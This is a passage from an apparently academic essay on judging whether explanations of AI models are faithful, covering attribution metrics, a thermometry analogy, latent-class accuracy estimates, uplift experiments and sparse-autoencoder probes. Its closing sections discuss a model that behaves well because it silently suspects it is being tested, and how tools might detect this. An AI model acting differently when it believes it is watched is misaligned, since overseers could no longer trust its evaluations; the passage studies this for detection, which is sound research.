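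The guarantee also covers only exact values. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and no computer can try every order in which to switch them on, so software samples a few combinations or blocks out whole groups of pixels. Integrated gradients needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, but it also estimates an average instead of computing it exactly. Checking that the scores add up to the right total is easy and catches some errors, but many wrong sets of scores have the right total.

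Even exact Shapley values depend on how the model responds to inputs that are part baseline and part real. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this could distort the values when the mixed inputs are unlike anything in the training data. The axioms don't rule this out, because they hold whether or not the model's responses to such inputs are meaningful. Shapley values for the wrapped film-review model would satisfy every axiom, even though they would partly reflect how the wrapper treats broken sentences.

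## Using agreement between metrics as evidence

Scientists once had to choose between thermometers without knowing any true temperatures, as Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Every thermometer read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but they disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, scientists would have had to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which they could only learn from a thermometer.

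In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to produce known temperatures by mixing hot and cold water. One mixture should have been halfway between freezing and boiling, or 40 on his scale. A mercury thermometer read 38.6 and an alcohol thermometer read 33.7, so he favoured mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

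Henri Victor Regnault's experiments, published in 1847, assumed much less. He reasoned that a type of thermometer cannot be giving true temperatures if two instruments of that type disagree. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers passed, since two filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees.

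Regnault's test assumes little more than that an object has one temperature at a time. It can rule out an instrument, but it can't show that one is right, because all air thermometers could be wrong in the same way. It also couldn't have decided between several types of thermometer if each had been consistent but they had differed from one another.

Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers, to correct for the small amount of air in their thin tubes. The correction was so small that errors in the mercury reading hardly mattered. Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*, in which people use a crude instrument to build a better one, which then corrects the first. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) describes an earlier step. People first trusted instruments because the readings roughly matched sensations of heat, and the instruments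 then showed that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, even though they feel warmer in winter.

### Where the comparison with metrics holds

Researchers can apply Regnault's test to a faithfulness metric by changing details that should not matter and checking whether its rankings stay the same. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of 13 attribution methods on documents such as forms and receipts, did this with faithfulness correlation and found very similar rankings whether the metric replaced 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the input. Other metrics are less stable, and Geng and colleagues found in networks with known circuits that a metric's error rate depended heavily on whether it replaced signals with zeros or with activations from another prompt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Tomsett and colleagues found some metrics depended strongly on settings whose influence their inventors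 had not documented.

Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers gave different readings for the same bath, but at all the temperatures Chang lists they agreed about which of two baths was hotter. Faithfulness metrics often differ even in how they rank methods. Tomsett and colleagues found that the method one metric ranked highest was often the one another ranked lowest.

The other problem is that an explanation may not have a single degree of faithfulness, whereas Regnault could assume that each object had a single temperature. An explanation can be right about one aspect of a model and wrong about another, and a model can have several true explanations.

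Thermometry also improved because scientists revised their theories of heat and their measurements of it in light of each other over a long period. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, argues that this process is harder in psychology, where researchers often depend on people's reports of experiences that nobody else can observe. Neural networks are easier to study in this respect, because anyone with the files can repeat an experiment exactly. But no theory of faithfulness predicts what value a metric should give, so researchers have less to correct their metrics against.

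### Why agreement can count as evidence

The biologist Richard Levins wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Schuster and Boge (2025) apply this idea to explanation methods in *How can we trust opaque systems?* LIME, SHAP and saliency maps have different faults, so an explanation that all of them produce is unlikely to result from one method's faults. Likewise, when metrics with different faults agree, their agreement is unlikely to result from one metric's faults.

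Schuster and Boge add that each method must first be reliable on its own, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. Agreement between two methods is also weak evidence if one method's explanation of a prediction matches the other's explanation of a quite different prediction. They accept that consistent methods can all be wrong, and call for tests on cases with a known explanation to find out how strongly consistency correlates with correctness.

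Isaac gives a strong example of agreement as evidence. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in several ways. Jean Perrin observed the jostling of small particles in a liquid, while Robert Millikan measured the charge of an electron using drops of oil. The methods relied on different theories but gave similar values, which would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no such number. Agreement between faithfulness metrics is weaker evidence. Their scores are on different scales, so usually they can agree only about which of two explanations is better, and two metrics that chose at random would agree half the time.

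The value of such agreement depends on how accurate the metrics are and whether they make the same errors. Suppose two metrics each pick the more faithful of two explanations with probability a, and their errors are independent. They are both right with probability a² and both wrong with probability (1 − a)², so

P(right, given that they agree) = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

| Accuracy of each metric | Correlation between their errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
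|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 (independent) | 58% | 84% |
| 70% | 0.5 | 79% | 75% |
| 70% | 1 (all errors shared) | 100% | 70% |
| 40% | 0 (independent) | 52% | 31% |

When three independent metrics, each with an accuracy of 70 per cent, all agree, they are right 93 per cent of the time. But agreement between metrics that are usually wrong makes a conclusion less likely to be true, so researchers need some evidence that their metrics are more accurate than chance. Tests with explanations known to be false provide some of this evidence, at least for comparisons with random explanations.

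The table also shows why high agreement can mislead. Two metrics that agree 79 per cent of the time might each be only 70 per cent accurate if they make many of the same errors. Assuming that the errors were independent would lead us to conclude that each metric was 88 per cent accurate.

### Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

Medical researchers often have to judge a test for a disease when no perfect test, or *gold standard*, exists to check it against. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests by using both on two populations. Let p be the share of a population that has the disease. Each test has a sensitivity, Se, which is the chance that it detects the disease when present, and a specificity, Sp, which is the chance that it correctly gives a negative result. If the tests' errors are independent,

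P(both positive) = Se1 × Se2 × p + (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) × (1 − p)

The other three combinations of results have similar equations. The four probabilities add up to 1, so each population gives three independent equations. Two populations give six, enough to solve for the six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates).

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, and each test must work equally well in both. The tests must also be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether an animal is infected, knowing one test's result doesn't help us predict the other's. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* explains that one population is enough with three tests.

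Dawid and Skene published a related method in 1979 for judging several annotators who label the same items. It estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of error, uses those error rates to update the estimated labels, and repeats until the estimates settle.

The calculation is simpler for metrics that choose between two explanations. Give a metric 1 point when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. If its accuracy is a, its average is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. Now multiply the points of two metrics, i and j, for each pair of explanations. The product is 1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is 2P(i and j agree) − 1. If their errors are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

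(2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1) = 2P(i and j agree) − 1

The right-hand side contains only the rate of agreement, which researchers can count without knowing which explanation is better. Suppose metrics A and B agree on 62 per cent of pairs, A and C on 56 per cent, and B and C on 54 per cent. The right-hand sides are then 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only A's accuracy:

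(2a_A − 1)² = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36

So 2a_A − 1 = 0.6, and A's accuracy is 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) warns against this kind of simplification. If judges are better at recognising one answer than the other, their errors can be independent among items with the same correct answer but not across all items. Here the two answers are "the first explanation" and "the second explanation", so researchers can avoid the problem by shuffling the order of the explanations.

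The method also requires assuming that most of the metrics beat chance, because accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce exactly the same rates of agreement as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. When the metrics are weak, it needs a lot of data. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error could easily lower the agreement between B and C from 54 to 52.4 per cent, which would raise the estimate of A's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.89.

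Shared errors are a more serious problem because collecting more data does not remove them. Suppose A and B agree on 72 per cent of pairs instead of 62 because they make some of the same mistakes. Their estimated accuracies rise to 0.91 and 0.77, while the estimate for C falls to 0.57. The method therefore overestimates the accuracy of the two metrics with a common fault and underestimates that of the independent one. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) derives the general form of this bias.

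With three metrics, the rates of agreement would not reveal shared errors, because some set of three accuracies can usually fit all three rates. Four metrics give six rates but only four unknown accuracies, so there may be no set of accuracies that fits every rate, which would expose the shared errors. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends the approach to larger groups of classifiers. A fault common to all the metrics could still go unnoticed.

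Nobody appears to have published estimates of this kind for faithfulness metrics, and the closest uses are in other areas. *ExeCRE* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene method to computer-generated programs, estimating each program's reliability from the agreement between their outputs. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to two language models that classify code comments, but starts from a set of human labels, which faithfulness researchers do not have. A sensible first trial would use networks with a known mechanism, where researchers could compare the estimates with the metrics' actual accuracy.

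### Whether the metrics make independent errors

Conditional independence often fails in medicine. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons: tests may measure the same substance in the body, or severe cases may be easier for all of them to detect. In *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, two of the four tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers added terms to their model for errors that those two might share.

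Faithfulness metrics such as comprehensiveness, sufficiency and pixel flipping have similar problems. They all use inputs with parts missing, and Manna and Sett (2024) point out in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* that such metrics do not check whether these inputs resemble the model's training data. If a model behaves unusually on such inputs, several metrics can go wrong together, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency did with the wrapper built by Hsia and colleagues.

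Metrics can also share a bias toward explanation methods that resemble them. Manna and Sett give the example of LIME, which alters the input and observes the effect, much as many metrics do. In *DocXEval*, occlusion and feature ablation, which both score a part of the input by replacing it, were among the best methods on the faithfulness metrics. Nearly all of those metrics also replace parts of the input, and they used the same replacement values as the methods. *DocXEval* chose the values that disturbed the model's performance least, which should reduce the problem, but any remaining distortion affected both the methods and the metrics. Similarity doesn't fully explain the rankings, though, because raw attention also ranked near the top and involves no replacement.

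Five of the metrics in *DocXEval* had strongly correlated rankings, and all five replace parts of the input. Infidelity, which adds noise instead, did not correlate with any of them. However, infidelity gave nearly identical scores to most methods, so its lack of correlation is only weak evidence that the other five share errors. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found a similar pattern on images. Metrics that remove or restore pixels step by step, and those that correlate importance scores with the model's output, tended to rank methods alike. A metric designed to correct faults in the correlation-based ones gave different rankings.

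Researchers disagree about how to interpret correlations between metrics. *DocXEval* treats agreement as a possible source of confidence and also as a sign that one of the metrics may be redundant. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses correlations to find redundant metrics and those that measure different things. A high correlation fits both readings, because accurate metrics agree and so do metrics with the same bias.

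Even metrics that work in completely different ways may make errors on the same pairs of explanations, because some pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose two metrics are each right 90 per cent of the time on easy pairs and 50 per cent on hard ones, with equal numbers of each and no other connection between their errors. Each is 70 per cent accurate overall, and they agree 66 per cent of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula for independent metrics would put their accuracy at 78 per cent.

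Agreement between metrics is stronger evidence when the metrics have different weaknesses. For example, AXE looks for similar cases in real data, so it avoids the broken inputs that comprehensiveness needs, but it can credit a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses. If both metrics score the same explanation higher, neither weakness obviously explains the result. Agreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency is weaker evidence, since broken inputs could explain both results.

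### Training on one metric and testing on another

Agreement on a fixed set of explanations doesn't show what happens when someone tries to improve a score. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a procedure called FaithMATE:

1. A model answers each question several times, writing a chain of thought each time.
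2. One metric scores the chains, and the researchers pick the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring.
3. They train the model to write chains like the best one, either by imitation alone or by contrast with the worst.
4. They score the trained model's new chains with the other metrics.

The experiments used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. Five of the six metrics were *contextual*, meaning they examine the text without changing the model's weights. These were Early Answering, Adding Mistakes, Filler Tokens, Paraphrasing and CC-SHAP, which Zaman and Srivastava had tested with edited facts. The sixth, a *parametric* metric, makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind each step of the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. CC-SHAP was too slow to use in training, so it was used only for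 testing.

| Metric used in training | Metrics used in testing | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| One of four contextual metrics | The other three | 96 of 144 |
| One of four contextual metrics | The parametric metric | 40 of 48 |
| The parametric metric | All five contextual metrics | 47 of 55 |

If the training had no effect on the other metrics, about half the scores would rise by chance. The metrics therefore have something in common, but these counts include very small rises. The average gain was 0.020 with the contrast method and 0.013 with imitation, on scales with a range of 1 or 2. Results also varied by model. On the science questions, training on one contextual metric raised another in 75 per cent of cases for Llama and 54 per cent for Gemma.

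Metrics may agree because they share a sensitivity to something other than faithfulness. Early Answering, Adding Mistakes and Filler Tokens all give higher scores when damaging the chain lowers the model's confidence, so training that makes the model more confident after an intact chain can raise all three scores at once. The examples that Sun and colleagues examined fit this account, since most gains that appeared on several contextual metrics came from chains that better supported the chosen answer. In one case, a model had chosen "a spa trip" as a way to improve health while arguing that spas might not do so. After training, it argued that spas provide rest and that rest is healthy. The new chain is more consistent with the answer, but it may not be closer to how the model chose that answer.

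Transfer to and from the parametric metric is more convincing, because that metric changes the model's weights and doesn't damage any text. Still, scores on both kinds of metric could rise if training made the model's answers easier to change. Paraphrasing offers a partial check, since its score is good when the answer stays the same after a change of wording. Paraphrasing scores improved in only 19 of 36 cases when another contextual metric was the target, and got worse in 8 of 12 cases when the target was Adding Mistakes. Sun and colleagues suggest that training a model to respond to damage can make it respond to harmless changes too. They say that they measured agreement between the metrics and did not try to verify that any of them is valid.

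### When disagreement is not an error

The argument from agreement assumes that the metrics are meant to measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons why metrics might disagree. People may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share an idea but apply it to different claims about a model, or they may agree on the claim but measure it with different errors. Checking whether metrics converge makes sense in the last case. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement between attribution metrics comes from applying a shared idea of faithfulness to different claims.

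Two metrics can disagree about an explanation even when both scores are correct. Suppose a film review contains both "great" and "superb", either word is enough for the model to call the review positive, and an explanation highlights only "great". The explanation scores well on sufficiency, because "great" alone preserves the prediction, but badly on comprehensiveness, because "superb" preserves the prediction when "great" is removed. How often the metrics disagree therefore can't be used to estimate a common error rate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that different ways of dividing a network into parts can suit different purposes.

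This is a strong objection to estimating accuracy from agreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It applies less to comparing two ways of measuring one claim, such as two replacements for the deleted words. Such metrics measure the same thing, but they also work in similar ways, so they are more likely to share errors. Agreement is most useful as evidence when metrics measure the same claim by different means, and few existing pairs clearly do.

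Agreement can still be useful when metrics measure different properties. If one explanation is better than another on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, a user who needs either property has reason to prefer it. This conclusion requires each metric to measure its own property accurately, but the metrics' errors don't have to be independent.

Researchers can measure agreement on the model they want to understand, so they don't have to assume that results from a built network or a planted behaviour carry over to it. They do have to assume that the metrics' errors are independent, which rates of agreement cannot fully establish. They can check this by measuring how often two metrics are both wrong on a network with a known mechanism. If each is wrong on 30 per cent of pairs and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about 9 per cent. But using that result to interpret agreement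 on a real model again assumes that results carry over.

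## Judging explanations by success at practical tasks

Some researchers propose judging explanations by how much they help someone predict, debug or change a model. For example, if a model keeps misdescribing a function, an explanation is useful if it leads the programmer to the right fix more often than rereading the conversation does. This test needs no true explanation to compare against, because anyone can observe whether a prediction came true or a repair worked. But treating success as evidence of faithfulness assumes that explanations help because they are faithful.

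Tests of explanations on practical tasks are still uncommon. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to survey 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Of these papers, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11 per cent included a study with users. The team also questioned 34 people who had used explanation methods in their work. About three quarters had found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44 per cent complained that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

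### The form of the test

The test needs a task with a measurable score and a baseline, which is the score that the same person or model gets without the explanation. The result is the *uplift*:

uplift = score with the explanation − score without it

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman summarises a more formal version that she developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. They treat the task as a decision in which someone must choose an action without knowing some fact about the world, such as whether a patient will recover. A scoring rule assigns each action a score that depends on that fact. An explanation has value if it leads to choices that score better.

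Many experiments of this kind find little improvement, and it is hard to tell whether the explanation was poor or the task left little room to improve. Suppose 95 per cent of patients benefit from a drug. A doctor who prescribes it to everyone is right 95 per cent of the time, so no explanation can raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Hullman recommends first calculating how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from the details of each case, compared with making the same choice every time, and then how much those details would add to the judgements people already make. An experiment with users is worth running only if both figures are high.

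The most common kind of explanation, a list of importance scores, is computed from a patient's data and the model's prediction, so it contains no information about the patient beyond what they already provide. An ideal decision-maker who had both would gain nothing from it. People can still benefit, because they don't extract everything from the data by themselves.

This result concerns facts about the patient. An explanation can give even an ideal reasoner new information about how the *model* will behave, because the reasoner has seen only one of the model's outputs. A test of faithfulness should therefore use questions about the model. The usual measure is *counterfactual simulatability*, how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model does on changed inputs.

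### Finding odd behaviours and their causes

Most tests of this kind have used narrow settings, such as a hint that researchers plant in a question. Karvonen and colleagues wanted behaviours that had arisen naturally, so they built an automatic pipeline to find them:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.
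2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30 per cent of the time. For each, it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
3. Opus investigates the cause with about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and a third model uses the fixed question to count how many show the behaviour.
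4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation. Weakly supported investigations drop out.

One investigation costs about two dollars. One of them traced Gemma's mistake about the function randomNum to its parameter names, "max" and "min".

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of edits rather than on the explanations, many of which probably miss part of the cause. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved it by at most 15, and discard the rest. Renaming the parameters moved the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Showing the function without the surrounding script moved the rate only from 87 to about 93 per cent, so a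 claim that this edit matters would be false. The false claims are plausible because Opus had picked out each of them as worth testing.

Further filters removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose results were not reproduced in a second attempt. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma-3-27B.

### Three tools without uplift

A second language model, the predictor, read a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It saw nothing else in the baseline condition, but in the others it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the studied model's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. It could not edit the prompt or alter the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

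The table gives AUROC scores for Gemma-3-27B, where 0.5 is guessing.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. Opus also gained nothing on a second target, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, and had another model search overnight for better prompts and settings, but none of these changes made the tools help.

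The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, mostly to say that the edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

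Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools' outputs rarely connect causes to effects. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But they found an explicit statement from the autoencoder that one caused the other for only three of the 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Adding these hints to the baseline prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so nearly everything useful in them was already visible in the conversation.

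The same kinds of tools have succeeded in auditing games, perhaps because an investigator there can look for traces of the narrow training, which nothing in the conversation explains. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the conversation, where anyone can read it.

It is unclear how much better a tool could have done. Activations may not contain the causal relationship, in which case a tool would have to examine weights or circuits, or they may contain it and current tools fail to extract it. Hullman recommends calculating how much room there was for uplift, but we can't do that here because nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the experiment.

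Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models could suggest the right hypotheses from a description alone, using four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model included the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have included hints, but the result suggests that the hypotheses these tools produce should also be compared with a baseline.

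### A positive result for models' own explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more encouraging conclusion about written explanations. They asked 18 language models questions built from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, given their age, sex and test results. Each model explained its answer. A predictor then had to predict the same model's answer about another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Using real cases avoids the strange inputs that random edits produce.

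Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, divides the uplift by the largest uplift possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 70.4 to 81.2 per cent. They therefore removed 36.5 per cent of the errors (10.8 / 29.6), the highest figure of the 18. The lowest was 11.0 per cent, for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B.

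Some results were worse than the averages suggest. On dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, the average gain was only 6 per cent, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a gain of −30 per cent. GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. In tests of ten of the models, between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer.

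A gain in task performance also doesn't show that an explanation describes the particular model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
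| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than borrowed ones in every model family. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the borrowed explanations, written without access to the model in question, still produced 88 to 95 per cent of the gain.

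Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When a case changed but the model's answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation often expected a different answer. For example, gpt-oss-20b made this mistake 35 per cent of the time without explanations and 18 per cent with them. The size of the gain therefore depended partly on the predictor. Stronger predictors made the mistake less often and gained about 5 percentage points overall, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones.

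Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on the odd behaviours they had found and got a different result. Two Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help predictors. After training on the pipeline's explanations, the same models helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. A heart disease record has a handful of features with well-known meanings, whereas a long conversation can contain many possible causes of a behaviour. The pipeline also selected behaviours that had surprised a capable model.

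### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on practical tasks because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued that if SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should improve probes. A probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

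"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tests probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising basketball players' names or ungrammatical sentences. The tests cover plentiful data, very little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test examples unlike the training ones. Most of these settings simulate a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options did not improve the final result on average.

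The comparison also shows how much uplift depends on the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. On a subset of 60 datasets, SAE probes that could use every token won on 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes were still reading only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a blog post about the project, they say promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

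Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether probes could detect harmful requests disguised by tricks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.99, and outperformed the SAE probes. This result and similar ones elsewhere led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

The baseline was so strong that no method could have improved on it much, so the result is informative only in showing that the SAEs did worse. The SAEs did help in a way that the scores don't reflect. From their features, the team learned that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and could fix the data before training either kind of probe. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find a similar flaw in data, but then found that an ordinary probe could reveal it too.

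Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments don't test whether SAEs find the right features. He thinks they instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He expects that even an SAE which perfectly decomposed a model's activations into understandable concepts might not produce better probes. Smith and colleagues had also become unsure whether an ideal SAE should do so, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede that true features might help only slightly. Smith and colleagues still regard repeated failure as a bad sign, because a major advance in understanding models should make it easy to find tasks where it helps.

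Another defence of SAEs, from *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), is that their failures mostly involve concepts the researcher names in advance, such as harmful intent. Someone who already knows the concept can train a probe for it directly, without the information loss from an SAE's reconstruction. SAEs tend to succeed when nobody has specified the concept, as when researchers ask what distinguishes news headlines that attract readers. This account fits the results well, but researchers also need to compare discoveries with what people or language models would have suggested without an SAE.

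Newer results are also mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares SAE features with a baseline that doesn't use them. The features did better at matching items between formal proof languages, by 0.03 to 0.30 depending on the pair. On seven programming languages, the differences ranged from −0.06 to +0.01, and another baseline that used plain strings beat the SAE features on all seven.

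### What usefulness says about truth

An explanation can help a predictor anticipate a model's answers without being true of that model. The borrowed explanations in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues may have helped by supplying background knowledge. If an explanation mentions that chest pain during exercise is a sign of heart disease, a predictor can use this to anticipate the answers of almost any competent model. The borrowed explanations may also have been true of the model, since models trained on similar data may weigh the same symptoms for the same reasons. We can't tell from the gain which of these happened. The extra gain from a model's own explanation, 2 to 4 points, is better evidence of faithfulness, but it probably underestimates faithfulness because it excludes any true reasons that the models share.

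Features can also be useful without being true. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with randomly set components did nearly as well as ordinary ones at sparse probing.

Claims about mechanisms are even harder to test by prediction. Different formulas for XOR give the same output for every input, so an observer with the wrong formula for how a network computes XOR will still predict its outputs perfectly. An observer with the right formula could do better only on a task that involves changing something inside the network.

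A true explanation can also fail to help. The observer may already know what it says, as with most of the autoencoder's hints about Gemma, or the explanation may answer a different question. The descriptions of famous streamers might have been accurate about what Gemma's activations represented, even though they gave the wrong idea of where the name came from. Length also matters. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' short explanations, averaging 135 words, helped predictors more than their full reasoning, which averaged 722. This doesn't show that the full reasoning was less faithful, because the relevant part may have been harder to find.

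A calculation with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose half of a set of explanations are true, true ones help 60 per cent of the time, and false ones help 50 per cent of the time by supplying background knowledge. An explanation that helps is then true with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 55%

which is hardly better than before the test. Now suppose researchers count only uplift beyond what a borrowed explanation provides. If true explanations pass this stricter test 50 per cent of the time and false ones 10 per cent, passing raises the probability to 0.5 / 0.6, or 83 per cent. Failing lowers it to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36 per cent. A good control does more for the argument than a larger uplift does, and failure remains fairly weak evidence of falsehood.

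### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Anyone who can run the model can answer the questions in Karvonen and colleagues' test without a tool, by editing the prompt and seeing what happens. They consider this largely unavoidable, because a test needs known answers. They therefore use checkable questions of the same form as the uncheckable ones. Success would then be a reason to trust the tool more on questions whose answers can't be checked, and failure would be a bad sign.

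A model may behave well because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Removing the signs of a test from the prompt would not settle whether this was the reason. The edit would also change the situation, and the model might respond to that change rather than to the absence of suspicion. Researchers could instead suppress whatever in the activations seems to represent the suspicion, but they would then have to assume that they had changed nothing else.

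A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Like many planted behaviours, this suspicion involves a concept missing from the conversation, so activation tools may be better at detecting it than their failure on natural behaviours suggests. The results are discouraging on whether the tools can show that the suspicion *caused* the behaviour, because their outputs almost never linked a cause to its effect, even when an experiment had shown the link.

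Success on checkable questions supports trust on this one only if the uplift comes from information about the model, which borrowed explanations help to establish. The tool must also work when the cause is an internal state instead of a phrase in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues see some overlap between these two kinds of cause, since many of their edits change how the model interprets its input. But they kept only behaviours with a concrete cause that a single edit could isolate, and the suspicion case has no such cause.

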